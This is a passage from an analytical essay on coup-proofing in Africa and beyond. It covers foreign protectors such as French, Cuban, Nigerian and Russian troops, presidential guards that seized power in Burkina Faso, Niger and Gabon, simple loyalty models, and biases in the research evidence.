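The officers of a local guard went to school with army officers, marry into their families and hear their complaints. Foreign soldiers mostly lack these ties. Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at Oxford Analytica (not Jonathan Powell, who co-wrote *Global instances of coups*), makes this argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026). He thinks a foreign force has no local interests competing for its loyalty, and that it may deter plotters who believe it fights better than their own army.

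Foreigners also find it hard to take the ruler's place, which eases the guardianship dilemma. Even a heavily armed foreign captain who seized the palace couldn't hope, as a local colonel could, that the army and the public would accept him as president.

In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, with a few dozen men. They overthrew the president and brought back Ahmed Abdallah, whom Denard had helped to defeat three years earlier. Denard's mercenaries then commanded Abdallah's presidential guard, which South Africa paid for, and it protected him for eleven years. In November 1989 Abdallah was shot dead in his office while Denard was in the room. A French court acquitted Denard of the killing in 1999. The guard controlled the islands for about three weeks after Abdallah's death, but France and South Africa both wanted Denard gone, and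 he left when French troops arrived. He seized power there again in 1995, and the French removed him after about a week. His men could take a small state but couldn't keep it without a foreign government's support.

A foreign force may also have less reason to fight than a local guard. The guard resists a coup partly because the plotters can't credibly promise to keep it. Plotters can make a more believable promise to a foreign government, because they will often need its money, weapons or recognition once they are in office. They have good reason to leave its base and its mining contracts alone. Roughly speaking, a foreign patron gains by rescuing the ruler when

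pB − C > W

Here p is the chance that the rescue works, B is the value to the patron of keeping the ruler, C is the patron's losses in lives, money and reputation, and W is the value it expects to get from the plotters if it stays out. The formula assumes that a failed rescue gains the patron nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10, C is 2 and p is 0.8. A rescue is then worth 6. If the plotters are hostile and W is 1, the patron sends its troops. If they offer to honour its contracts and W is 7, it stays out, even though it preferred the old ruler. Foreign protection should therefore be most reliable against plotters who are also the patron's enemies.

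### French and Cuban troops

Gabon became independent from France in 1960, and in 1964 its army had only a few hundred men. On the night of 17 February, soldiers led by young officers seized President Léon M'ba and made him announce his own defeat on the radio. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, sent troops from bases in Senegal and Congo-Brazzaville. The troops landed the next day and captured the rebels' barracks by 19 February. About twenty people died, most of them Gabonese soldiers. M'ba returned to office and remained president until his death in 1967.

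In the worldwide data, plotters who capture the ruler have about an 84 percent chance of success, and a palace guard can seldom do much after the capture. Gabon's plotters captured the president and still lost, because a much stronger army reached the capital before they had secured control of the country.

France's defence agreement with Gabon required a Gabonese request before French troops could act. M'ba was being held captive, and French officials reportedly got a letter from his vice-president after the troops had acted, then backdated it. If so, the treaty didn't determine whether France intervened. Six months earlier, de Gaulle had chosen not to save President Fulbert Youlou of neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville when strikers and crowds forced him out, although French troops were in the country.

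Cuba protected the government of Angola in a similar way. It had sent thousands of soldiers in 1975 to help the MPLA, a Marxist movement, win power. On 27 May 1977, supporters of Nito Alves, a former interior minister whom the party had just expelled, attacked a prison, took the radio station in the capital and killed several senior leaders. An army brigade backed them. Cuban troops retook the radio station and helped defeat the brigade, and President Agostinho Neto kept power. His government then carried out a purge that killed thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands.

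Angola's other patron was the Soviet Union, and Alves had presented himself as Moscow's friend. Some historians suspect that Soviet officials knew of the plot and said nothing. Even a ruler with two foreign patrons may have the support of only one during a coup.

In 1999 France again had to decide whether to protect a ruler from a coup, this time President Henri Konan Bédié of Ivory Coast. Soldiers mutinied on 23 December over pay, including bonuses for a peacekeeping mission, and the next day General Robert Guéï announced that he had removed Bédié. France had a defence agreement with the country and about 550 soldiers at a base beside Abidjan's airport. By most accounts President Jacques Chirac was inclined to help, but his prime minister, Lionel Jospin, refused. The French sheltered Bédié and flew him to Togo.

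A rescue would have been far riskier in Abidjan than in Libreville. French troops would have had to fight much of the Ivorian army on behalf of an unpopular president, in a country where some 20,000 French citizens lived. France also had less to lose by staying out, since its base remained open under Guéï. France also stayed out in August 2023, when officers in Gabon overthrew Ali Bongo, whose father had succeeded M'ba.

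### Nigeria saves Benin's president

On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by a lieutenant-colonel, Pascal Tigri, declared on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. But the Republican Guard had kept them out of his residence, and they had not captured him. Benin's government asked Nigeria, its much larger neighbour, for help. Nigerian jets helped drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp, and ground troops followed. France provided surveillance and logistical support. By that evening Talon had said on television that the government had control.

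Nigeria and Benin both announced the intervention at the time, so there is little doubt about who took part. It is less clear whether the Republican Guard would have won alone. The guard protected the president during the first hours, and the Nigerians then helped to defeat plotters who had already failed to reach him. Nigeria probably found it easier to intervene because the plotters did not hold the president. They did hold him in Niger's 2023 coup, after which ECOWAS, the West African bloc to which Nigeria and Benin belong, threatened to use force but never did.

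Protection from a neighbour has some advantages over a resident foreign guard. Talon didn't have to keep Nigerian troops beside his palace, where his own officers might have resented them. Nigeria shares a long border with Benin and has its own reasons to fear another military government there. But only a ruler with a strong and friendly neighbour can get this kind of help.

According to *South Africa Alleges Russian Links to Coup Suspect* (2026), a Bloomberg item, South African prosecutors allege that Russia helped finance an attempted escape by Kemi Séba, an activist who praised the plotters online and is wanted in Benin over the coup attempt. He denies the allegations. Even if true, they concern events after the coup attempt and don't show that Russia took part in it.

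### Niger, August 2026

Russia has become the main supplier of foreign protection in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French troops and invited in Russians, first from the private Wagner Group and then from Africa Corps, which Russia's defence ministry controls. Estimates put the Russian force in the three countries at 1,700 to 2,000 men, according to the Los Angeles Times. Niger may have only 200 to 300 of them.

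That small force fought in Niger's capital, Niamey, on 29 August 2026. Ehigiator reports in *Niger Junta Regains Control as Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* that the first shots came at about one in the morning. The rebels were mostly young men from the special forces, some of whom had come from fighting jihadists in Tillabéri and Dosso. They seized Air Base 101, which is beside the international airport and houses the headquarters of Africa Corps. From there they announced that General Abdourahamane Tiani was no longer head of state.

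The rebels tried to take the presidential palace, about 11 kilometres away, and the state television station, but the presidential guard drove them back. State television went off the air for a little over an hour. PressAfrik's *Niger* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, says the rebels held the base until Saturday evening and hoped other army units would join them, but none did. The defence ministry called the fighting a limited mutiny, but the statement removing Tiani makes it a coup attempt by Powell and Thyne's definition.

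Several independent accounts agree that the Russians fought. A diplomat told the news agency AFP that the presidential guard had retaken the base with Russian help and that several rebels had died. Russia's ambassador said the same, and Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026) reports that a Nigerien military delegation later went to thank Africa Corps. Accounts differ on who asked for their help. Bakary Sambe, director of the Timbuktu Institute, a Senegalese research centre, says the base's own commanders did, while a Premium Times report on allAfrica, an African news service, attributes the request to Tiani.

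Outsiders cannot tell how much the Russians mattered. Analysts told the Associated Press that the battle could have gone either way until the Russians stepped in. But the guard had already protected the palace and the television station, and time was passing without anyone joining the rebels. Coup attempts depend heavily on persuading other units that the plotters will win, so this one may have been failing before the Russians attacked. Russia has a commercial interest in taking the credit, and Niger's generals have an interest in playing down the foreign role. The political scientist Alex Thurston also thinks that Algeria's air force supported the loyal troops.

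The rebels may have drawn the Russians into the fight. According to the Premium Times report, they attacked the Russians at the base before anyone had asked Africa Corps for help, and the Russians first fired in self-defence. Plotters who had left the Russians alone and promised to keep them on might have met a different response. Russia has strong reasons to back Tiani, since its arrangements in all three countries depend heavily on the men now in power. But one battle in which the rebels attacked the foreign troops can't show what those troops would do if a general offered them a better deal.

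### The disputed plot in Equatorial Guinea

Foreigners can also warn a ruler before a coup starts. On 4 September 2026 the French magazine *Jeune Afrique* reported that Russian intelligence had done so in Equatorial Guinea, an oil-producing state in Central Africa, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Equatoriale* (2026), an item from the Vatican news agency Fides. The Russians reportedly learned from tapped phone calls that a container of weapons was on its way from Europe to the port of Bata, and told the government in late June. The authorities then seized the weapons and arrested many associates of an opposition coalition's leaders.

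The coalition's leaders, the supposed plotters, denied the story and said that the regime had invented the plot to discredit them. The government of Equatorial Guinea, the supposed target, also "categorically" rejected the report in *El Gobierno de la República de Guinea Ecuatorial rechaza categóricamente las informaciones* (2026). El Periódico's *El vicepresidente de Guinea Ecuatorial desmiente un supuesto intento de golpe* (2026) quotes the vice-president, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, as saying that no Russian, American or Chinese service had sent a warning and that nobody had seized a container of weapons at Bata. *Jeune Afrique* stood by its anonymous sources in Malabo, the capital.

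The government would have equally good reason to deny the story whether it was true or false, because it makes the government look weak and dependent on Moscow. Without public evidence of the weapons or the calls, the episode can't count as a coup that foreign protectors prevented. There is better evidence for the Russian presence itself. allAfrica gives an estimate of 100 to 300 Africa Corps instructors and soldiers in the country, and Fides says they protect and train the presidential forces.

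Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, and for many years afterwards Moroccan soldiers helped to protect him. But a ruler's opponents can also hire foreign fighters. In 2004, Zimbabwe arrested a group of mercenaries led by Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, before they could fly on to overthrow Obiang. In December 2017, the authorities stopped another group, from Chad, Sudan and the Central African Republic, at the border with Cameroon.

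A foreign intelligence service, whose officers have no friends in the ruler's army, gives him another set of reports to compare with those of his own security chiefs. But it has as much reason to exaggerate plots as a local secret police force does, and a ruler who cannot tap the same telephones himself has little chance of checking its reports.

### Protecting the palace while losing the war

Mali shows that a foreign force may be little help against enemies other than the army. On 25 April 2026 two armed groups, the al-Qaeda-linked JNIM and a separatist movement, simultaneously attacked the capital, Bamako, the nearby garrison town of Kati, and several other places, and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Russia's Africa Corps helped to defend the seat of power. The ruler, General Assimi Goïta, took over the defence ministry and was still in charge on 24 November, when he met his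 commanders to review the country's security (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires*, 2026). But the attackers were insurgents rather than Malian officers, so Goïta's survival is weak evidence of how the Russians would perform in a coup.

Outside the capital, the same attacks went worse for the Russians, who lost the northern town of Kidal. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, an American research organization, told the Associated Press that for Africa Corps "the first priority is to sustain regimes" and fighting jihadists comes second. Powell describes rulers making roughly the same choice when they keep their best troops near the palace, but here a foreign government shares in the decision. Jihadists also attacked Niamey's airport in January and June 2026, and the June attack killed 11 soldiers and two civilians.

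Soldiers at the front notice when a ruler favors other troops. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), an analysis of the three Sahel governments, describes Niger as having two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else. The guard, which Tiani commanded for twelve years, gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units lose men on the borders. The special forces who rebelled in August had complained about their losses for months. The day before the mutiny, the government released four jihadists in exchange for 11 captured soldiers, although Tiani had rejected such bargaining when he took power.

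Most of this anger was about casualties and favouritism, and the Russians seem to have been a smaller cause. But the government probably made it worse by using them against Nigerien soldiers. The three juntas justify their rule partly by claiming to have restored national sovereignty, and officers will find that hard to believe when their government asks foreigners to shoot their colleagues. Tiani replaced his chief of staff on 11 September, but a new general in the capital does little for a unit short of ammunition. A purge also can't easily remove the grievances of whole battalions that the ruler still needs at the front.

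A ruler also has to keep the protector supplied and content. Africa Intelligence's *Africa Corps letter calls on Assimi Goïta to provide greater resources* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Russians asked Mali's government for more fuel for their operations. Goïta has since shown that he has other possible partners. On 10 November he met the head of US Africa Command, who offered help against jihadists, and he also received Iran's deputy defence minister. In the same period Mali decorated a Russian general who advises Vladimir Putin, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : le chef d'AFRICOM reçu par Assimi Goïta à Bamako* (2026).

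Having several patrons can give a ruler more bargaining power, much as having several security services does. But the patrons can also end up backing different officers, as Neto feared in 1977.

### When the protectors have troubles of their own

Mercenaries can turn on the government that sends them, as Wagner did in Russia in 2023. The group, run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had fought for Russia in Ukraine and protected governments in Africa. That June the defence ministry ordered such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. Sudan's Hemedti had faced a similar demand to merge his force into the army, and war had broken out there two months earlier.

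On 23 June, Prigozhin rebelled. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft. He then accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and called off the advance. He died in a plane crash two months later.

For about a day during Wagner's 2023 mutiny, the rulers of Mali and the Central African Republic relied on men whose employer was fighting the Russian state that supplied them. Neither ruler lost power, and Russia moved to bring Wagner's foreign business under its own officials. Africa Corps, which is under the defence ministry, took over in the Sahel, though around 1,000 Wagner fighters are thought to remain in the Central African Republic. A ministry force is less likely to march on Moscow, but it gives an African ruler less direct influence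 over his guards, who answer to a government with other priorities. Asad faced the same problem in 2024, when Russia gave him asylum but didn't save his regime.

Foreign guards can stay loyal and still fail, as Cuba's did in Venezuela. Cuba depended on Venezuelan oil, so it had much to lose if President Nicolás Maduro fell. Cuban officers guarded him, and Cuban advisers had helped Venezuela reorganize its military intelligence service to watch Venezuelan officers more closely. Maduro survived several plots, including an attempt in April 2019 by the opposition leader Juan Guaidó to win over the army.

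On 3 January 2026, United States forces attacked Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York. Cuba announced that 32 of its soldiers and intelligence officers had died. The available evidence suggests that the Cuban guards resisted, but their job was to stop Venezuelan conspirators, and they could not defeat an American raid with heavy air support. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of his officials and generals kept their posts. The Cubans may well have helped protect Maduro from his own army, but Venezuela also took other precautions, such as army-run businesses and rival militias, which make the Cubans' contribution impossible to measure.

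### Foreign instructors may do the opposite

These cases are too few and too different from one another to give a success rate for foreign protection. Rulers who bring in foreign guards also usually already fear their officers. Researchers are turning to the formal agreements behind such help. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how external security cooperation affects relations between governments and their armies now that bilateral defence agreements have multiplied.

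The evidence on foreign training is firmer. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley, who described their research in War on the Rocks, compared countries that received training under a large American programme, International Military Education and Training, with countries that didn't, between 1970 and 2009. The programme teaches respect for civilian control and human rights. Among countries that received no training in a given year, 2.7 percent had a coup attempt backed by soldiers the following year, compared with 5.3 percent of those that received it. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 24 percent without training and 42 percent with it.

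The risk remained roughly double after Savage and Caverley controlled for wealth, growth, the form of government, defence spending, divided armed forces and earlier coups. Training was also associated with more successful coups. They suggest that rulers can often use other kinds of aid to protect themselves. If an ally pays for an army's trucks, the ruler can spend the money he saves on a presidential guard. But he can't take back the knowledge, contacts and prestige that an officer gains at an American staff college, which help the officer persuade others to follow him.

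Two of their results support this explanation over the idea that training simply goes to unstable countries. Other American military aid had no significant effect on coups, and training had no clear link to coups that lacked military backing. If instability explained the pattern, some link would probably have appeared in both cases. The United States also tends to cut training after a coup, which should make the trained countries look safer than they are. But it may send more instructors where it expects trouble, for reasons that statistics on wealth or past coups don't capture, so the true effect could be smaller than a doubling.

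This finding counts against Quinlivan's view that better-trained officers attempt fewer coups, but his argument depends on a strong parallel military, which many countries in these data lacked.

Having foreigners train only the ruler's guard may not remove the danger, because guard officers can also turn against him. Gambia's ruler Yahya Jammeh put Lamin Sanneh, an officer with a master's degree from the American National Defense University, in command of his personal security force. He later purged Sanneh from the army. Sanneh moved to the United States and, with a small group of Gambian exiles, attacked Jammeh's palace in December 2014. The attack failed, and Sanneh died in it. His written plan used the vocabulary of American military doctrine.

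## When do a ruler's own guards turn on him?

Lamin Sanneh had to attack Jammeh's palace from outside because Jammeh had already removed him from his command. Officers who still control the guard can seize the ruler without leaving the grounds, as they did in Burkina Faso in 2015 and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. The coup in Burkina Faso collapsed within a week, but the guards in Niger and Gabon kept power.

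### Burkina Faso, September 2015

The Presidential Security Regiment protected Blaise Compaoré, who ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, and it survived his fall in the uprising of October 2014. According to Crisis Group's *Burkina Faso's Troubled Legacy of Dictatorship* (2015), the regiment had 1,200 to 1,300 of the country's roughly 10,000 troops, lived better than the rest of the army and held most of the weapons.

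The officers of Burkina Faso's presidential guard had a lot to lose under the transitional government in 2015. In mid-September a government commission called for the regiment to be dismantled, and General Gilbert Diendéré, who led the coup two days later, told Reuters that this proposal triggered it. Some officers also had reason to fear prison, because investigators were looking into the killing of President Thomas Sankara in the 1987 coup that brought Blaise Compaoré to power, and a few guard officers reportedly faced charges. Results from the examination of Sankara's remains were due the day after the 2015 coup began. Compaoré's political allies were angry too, because a new electoral law kept many of them, including Diendéré's wife, out of the October elections.

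On 16 September guardsmen burst in on a cabinet meeting and took the interim president, Michel Kafando, and his prime minister hostage. Plotters who capture the ruler usually win, but these guardsmen had little support outside their own barracks. *Thousands of New Sankaras* (Hagberg, 2015) describes a general strike and how residents of the capital, Ouagadougou, kept rebuilding barricades that the guardsmen tore down, until the soldiers were exhausted. The guard killed at least 14 people and could barely control the capital, let alone other towns.

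The army's commanders hesitated for days. Younger officers wanted to stop the coup, and in Bobo-Dioulasso, the second-largest city, protesters told the soldiers to hand over their weapons if they weren't going to use them. Army units then marched on the capital. On 22 September the guard agreed to disarm, and Kafando returned to office. The government dissolved the regiment, but Diendéré and a core of his men refused to disarm until the army stormed their base on 29 September, as DW (2015) reported.

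The guardsmen were less united than their officers had hoped. Hagberg reports claims that many young guardsmen felt betrayed, because they had wanted better working conditions and had not set out to overthrow the government.

### Niger, July 2023

General Tiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard since 2011. In March 2021 the guard defeated a coup attempt by other soldiers two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president. On 26 July 2023 Tiani detained Bazoum at home, which was easy because the president lived inside the guard's base (ADF, *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards*, 2023).

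Bazoum was reportedly about to replace Tiani. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by VOA, that Tiani acted to save himself. He sounded out a few commanders to make sure other forces wouldn't oppose him, and he waited until many troops had left for Independence Day celebrations in Diffa, a 20-hour drive from the capital.

Bazoum's guard had only about 2,000 men, according to Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023), so the army could probably have beaten it. On the first day, the presidency announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack if his guard didn't back down (Janes, 2023). That evening ten officers from the main branches of the security forces declared on television that they had removed him. The army's command backed them the next day, saying it wanted "to avoid a deadly confrontation between the different forces", according to The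 African's *Niger army backs coup to prevent bloodbath* (2023).

The army's reason is believable, since an attack to free Bazoum would have meant fighting around him in the capital. But some commanders may have agreed to the coup beforehand, and Reuters couldn't establish whom Tiani had consulted. At least one general gained from the coup. Crisis Group notes that Salifou Modi, whom Bazoum had demoted in March, became the junta's second in command. It also notes that in Niger's coups of 1999 and 2010 one branch of the forces took power and the rest then joined it, so Tiani had some reason to expect the same.

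### Gabon, August 2023

On 30 August, hours after Gabon's election commission announced that Ali Bongo had won a third term, Republican Guard officers arrested him and named their commander, General Brice Oligui Nguema, to lead a transition. World Politics Review's *In Post-Coup Gabon, It's Business as Usual* reports that they also put Bongo's wife, Sylvia, under house arrest and detained her eldest son, Noureddin.

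It is less clear what the guard stood to lose in Gabon. Nguema justified the coup to reporters by saying that Bongo had no constitutional right to a third term and that the election was flawed. Analysts quoted in *Gabon election results were a 'smokescreen' for soldiers to oust unpopular president* (Mednick, 2023) thought the soldiers had used public anger as an excuse for a well-organized takeover. The Conversation's *Gabon coup has been years in the making* points to a power struggle between Nguema and Sylvia Bongo, whose influence grew after her husband's stroke in 2018 and who may have been preparing Noureddin to succeed him. If so, Nguema could expect a smaller role under the next Bongo. The same article says that Nguema had lost his post as head of the president's security, but most reports say he still commanded the guard on the day of the coup.

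Nguema's closeness to the family didn't prevent this. He had been the last military aide to Bongo's father, Omar. Semafor's *Gabon coup* calls him Ali Bongo's cousin, but The Conversation's *Gabon coup* casts doubt on whether the two were related.

No other force fought for Bongo. An officer who resisted would have faced the guard, which was the best-equipped and best-funded part of the armed forces, as well as the crowds dancing in the streets of Libreville. In April 2025 Nguema won a presidential election.

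### The price of loyalty

A simple condition captures much of what these guards had to weigh. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability p and brings the guards a prize worth V, while a failed coup costs them a penalty L. If w is the value of what they expect from the ruler, they stay loyal when

w ≥ p×V − (1 − p)×L

Suppose, purely for illustration, that V = 100 and L = 60. If the guards have an even chance of success, the right-hand side is 50 − 30, so the ruler must give them at least 20 to keep them loyal. If he supplies them with tanks to protect him better, and the tanks raise their chance to 0.7, the right-hand side becomes 70 − 18, and he must give them at least 52. Each further increase of 0.1 in p raises that minimum by 16. If p were 0.375 or less, the guards would stay loyal even if he gave them nothing.

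This is the guardianship dilemma expressed as a price, since the guards best able to protect the ruler can charge him the most.

The ruler can also lose his guards by lowering w while p stays the same. Their loyalty depends on what they expect from him, so a plan to dissolve a guard or dismiss its commander can undo the effect of years of good pay. If Diendéré's officers expected to lose their unit and possibly face trial, staying loyal might have been worth −30 to them. On the same illustrative numbers, a coup is then the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 0.1875. That may explain why such a small force tried to take over a country whose population opposed it. Tiani's case is consistent with this. He commanded the same guard in 2021 and 2023, and the biggest known difference was that by 2023 he expected to lose his job. His chance of success may also have risen, since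 Bazoum had alienated at least one senior general.

Replacing a guard commander therefore poses a problem like that of a purge, but a worse one, because this officer controls access to the ruler. The ruler can't easily solve it with a promise, because nothing binds him to keep it. Some rulers' promises seem more believable than others'. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that governments founded by rebels last unusually long partly because the leader had to share control with his commanders during the war, which makes later deals between them credible. Bazoum inherited his guard from the previous president, and Kafando inherited his from a dictator the public had overthrown, so neither had that kind of history with his guards.

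The condition's main weakness is that it treats the guard as one person. Diendéré's reasons differed from those of a young guardsman who wanted better conditions. It also takes p as given, although p depends on what the rest of the army does. The guards in Burkina Faso and Niger were both small compared with the army, but in Burkina Faso the army marched on the capital, while in Niger its chief signed a statement of support.

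### Does a dangerous enemy keep officers loyal?

The loyalty condition leaves out the enemy that plotters would have to face after taking power. McMahon and Slantchev include this enemy in their model and argue that a strong one can keep officers loyal.

They put the value of ruling at 1 and the value of a general's position under the present ruler at b. A coup costs the general c whether or not it works. Let S be the chance that the coup succeeds and P the chance that the army then beats the enemy. A loyal general gets b only if the army beats the enemy, so loyalty is worth b×P. A coup is worth S×P − c. He stays loyal when

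c ≥ P×(S − b)

The enemy affects this condition only through P. McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, with a small threat of strength 1 and a large one of strength 4. Suppose the army has strength 4 and the ruler's own defences have strength 1. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, so S is 0.8. Against the small threat, P is also 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.44, which is more than the cost of a coup, c, so the general rebels. Against the large threat, P falls to 0.5 and the right-hand side to 0.275, which is less than c, so he stays loyal.

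The result depends on c, the plotters' losses from staging a coup. A strong enemy makes the rewards of a coup less likely to last but doesn't reduce those losses. If c were zero, P would drop out of the comparison and the enemy would make no difference.

McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should always pick the most capable general available and, if necessary, give him fewer weapons, because, unlike weapons, ability costs the ruler nothing. This contradicts Egorov and Sonin, who assume that a competent vizier is good at judging plots but no better at fighting the enemy. Real generals probably have some of both skills.

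The model fits palace guards less well than field armies because it assumes a single general who must face the enemy himself. A guard stationed in the capital can take power and leave the enemy to the regular army. When Tiani seized Bazoum, jihadists had been killing Nigerien soldiers in the border regions for years. McMahon and Slantchev cite Mali's 2012 coup as a case where the threat outlasted the ruler, since the northern rebellion continued. But the soldiers there also rebelled in the middle of a serious war. They blamed President Touré for the army's defeats, whereas the model assumes that the army's chance against the enemy is the same under either leader.

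### Letting outsiders win

Paine replies that officers can also betray a ruler by standing aside, and that whether they do depends heavily on how they expect to fare under the new government.

Another set of invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose officers get 20 from the ruler if he survives, nothing if they fight for him and lose, and 15 from the opposition if they let it win. With a 90 percent chance of defeating the uprising, they can expect 18 from fighting, so they fight. If the uprising grows and their chance drops to 60 percent, they can expect only 12, so they stay in barracks. Now suppose the opposition would imprison or kill them whatever they did, an outcome worth −60 to them. With the same 60 percent chance, they can expect −12 from fighting and −60 from standing aside, so they fight.

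The Egyptian and Tunisian armies in 2011 resembled the officers with a future under the opposition, and Asad's Alawite units resembled those without one.

The accounts therefore disagree about what happens when a ruler faces a growing threat from outside his government.

| Account | What the ruler does | What his soldiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional dilemma | Strengthens the army and accepts more coup risk | Attempt more coups |
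| McMahon and Slantchev | Strengthens the army, with limits if he is unsure how serious the threat is | Attempt fewer coups, unless they know the threat is smaller than he thinks |
| Paine | May prefer a less capable force that is tied to him | Abandon him if they could live under the outsiders, and defend him if they couldn't |

McMahon and Slantchev deliberately treat foreign armies and domestic rebels as the same kind of threat, but the evidence suggests that the difference matters. Talmadge and Piplani found fewer coup attempts during long wars between states, which fits McMahon and Slantchev's model. Sudduth and a co-author found more attempts during civil wars, which fits it less easily. Paine's argument helps explain part of this difference, since officers can more often imagine a career under a domestic opposition than under a foreign conqueror. It is less helpful in explaining why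 officers in a civil war would attempt a coup themselves.

### Do better-armed armies attempt more coups?

If strength makes soldiers dangerous, armies with more tanks should attempt more coups. Earlier studies measured strength by military spending. McMahon and Slantchev criticize this measure because a budget includes both salaries, which make officers more content, and equipment, which makes them more capable. In the loyalty condition, higher spending therefore raises both w and p.

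*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) uses a more direct measure, the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. It updates the data to 2019 and compares them with coup attempts worldwide since 1979. Of its 6,153 cases, each one country in one year, 155 had at least one attempt.

More heavily mechanised armies attempted fewer coups. The predicted chance of an attempt was 3.5 percent a year for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8 percent for one with about three per 100 soldiers, a higher ratio than in three-quarters of armies. Over ten years at those rates, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 30 percent for the first army and 17 percent for the second. Mechanisation had no clear effect on whether attempts succeeded.

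Choulis and colleagues considered several explanations. Tanks might make coups more likely by helping plotters seize a capital, or less likely by keeping officers happy. They favour a third explanation, that tanks make a coup more frightening to start. Plotters can't know how many units will join them, and many soldiers will die if mechanised units end up fighting one another. Tanks are also hard to hide and awkward to use in a city. During Turkey's failed coup in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases so that tanks couldn't leave. In Ghana in 1966, plotters sent infantry against the presidential residence to avoid detection.

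The statistics support the finding better than they support this explanation. Mechanisation still went with fewer coup attempts when Choulis and colleagues controlled for total spending and spending per soldier, which counts against the idea that tanks work simply as a gift to the army. But they had no data on what officers feared. Mechanisation also changes slowly, so the result comes largely from comparing different countries, and rich, stable countries tend to have both more tanks and fewer coups. The result held when they controlled for wealth, type of government and many other differences, though no list of controls can cover every difference. It also held in a separate test that allowed for the possibility that rulers who fear coups buy fewer tanks.

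Knowing how mechanised an army is also adds little to forecasts of coup attempts. Choulis and colleagues set aside part of their data and predicted the attempts in it. They scored the forecasts by how often a year with an attempt got a higher predicted risk than a year without one. The average score was 82.2 percent with mechanisation in the model and 81.7 percent without it, and the model without it did better in three of ten runs.

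The finding counts against the simplest version of the dilemma, in which strengthening the army always endangers the ruler. When several units have tanks, each is better able to start a coup but also has more to fear from the others. In the loyalty condition, the expected loss from failure rises, while p need not.

This reassurance doesn't apply to a guard that has most of the armour. Choulis and colleagues controlled for the presence of heavily armed counterweights, but they had no data on which units held the vehicles. They note that where only one loyal unit is mechanised, the army as a whole is probably not very mechanised. A country like Burkina Faso in 2015, which had most of its weapons in one regiment beside the palace, could therefore seem to have a weak army by their measure.

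## How far can the evidence on coup-proofing be trusted?

Choulis and colleagues had to allow for rulers who buy fewer tanks because they fear coups. Nearly every study of coup-proofing has a similar problem, because researchers can't assign presidential guards to countries at random. They have to compare rulers who chose to protect themselves with rulers who didn't, and the two groups probably faced different dangers to begin with.

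### Danger, calm and other causes

As with army pay, a protective measure looks less effective than it is if rulers adopt it because they are in danger. The bias reverses if they adopt it when they feel safe. Suppose a guard has no effect, and the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 2 percent in calm periods and 10 percent in tense ones. If rulers keep guards only in calm periods, a researcher who compares years with and without a guard will conclude that guards cut the risk by four-fifths.

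A third factor may also explain both why a ruler has coup-proofing and why he faces fewer coups. *Rethinking Coup Risk* (2018) studied 44 sub-Saharan countries between 1960 and 2000 and found a lower risk of coups where governments' policies favoured established rural elites. A ruler with strong rural allies may also find it easier to recruit and pay for a loyal guard. A study that ignored these alliances could attribute to the guard a reduction in coups that was due to the allies. Researchers can control for wealth or earlier coups, but they have no yearly data on discontent among a country's colonels.

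### Missing plots and missing rulers

Researchers can count only attempted coups. Officers who expect to fail usually don't try, so the plots that go ahead are the ones more likely to succeed. A guard force that deters weaker plots therefore changes which coups appear in the data.

Comparing success rates alone can make guards appear to help plotters even when they prevent coups. Suppose countries without guards have 100 strong plots, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and 100 weak ones, each with a 20 percent chance. If all the plotters go ahead, 80 of the 200 attempts succeed, or 40 percent. Now suppose that guards cut every plot's chance by a quarter, to 45 and 15 percent, and that the weak plotters give up. Of the 100 remaining attempts, 45 succeed. The guards have prevented 35 successful coups, yet the success rate has risen from 40 to 45 percent.

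This is one reason why a study can miss a real effect on success, as Böhmelt and Pilster may have done. It doesn't undermine De Bruin's finding that attempts against rulers with counterweights fail more often, because deterring weak plots should raise the success rate of those that remain. If guards deterred many weak plots, they would reduce the success of the remaining ones by more than she estimated. But she didn't find fewer attempts against these rulers, so her data contain little sign of such deterrence.

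Case studies have a related weakness when they start from regimes that lasted. Quinlivan's three cases leave out rulers who used some of the same methods and fell, such as Abd al-Rahman Arif of Iraq. His brother and predecessor, President Abd al-Salam Arif, had built up the Republican Guard in the 1960s with men from their tribe. In July 1968 the Guard's commander, Ibrahim al-Daud, joined the plot that overthrew Abd al-Rahman and brought the Baath party to power. Saddam Hussein then used the same force to protect himself. A study that began with Saddam would count the Guard as a success and miss its earlier failure under the Arifs.

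None of Quinlivan's three regimes fell to a coup after 1999. Foreign troops removed Saddam, rebels removed Bashar al-Asad, and the Saudi family still rules. This supports his argument better than their record up to 1999 does, although by then all three had survived their most dangerous years.

### Do rulers wait until it is safe?

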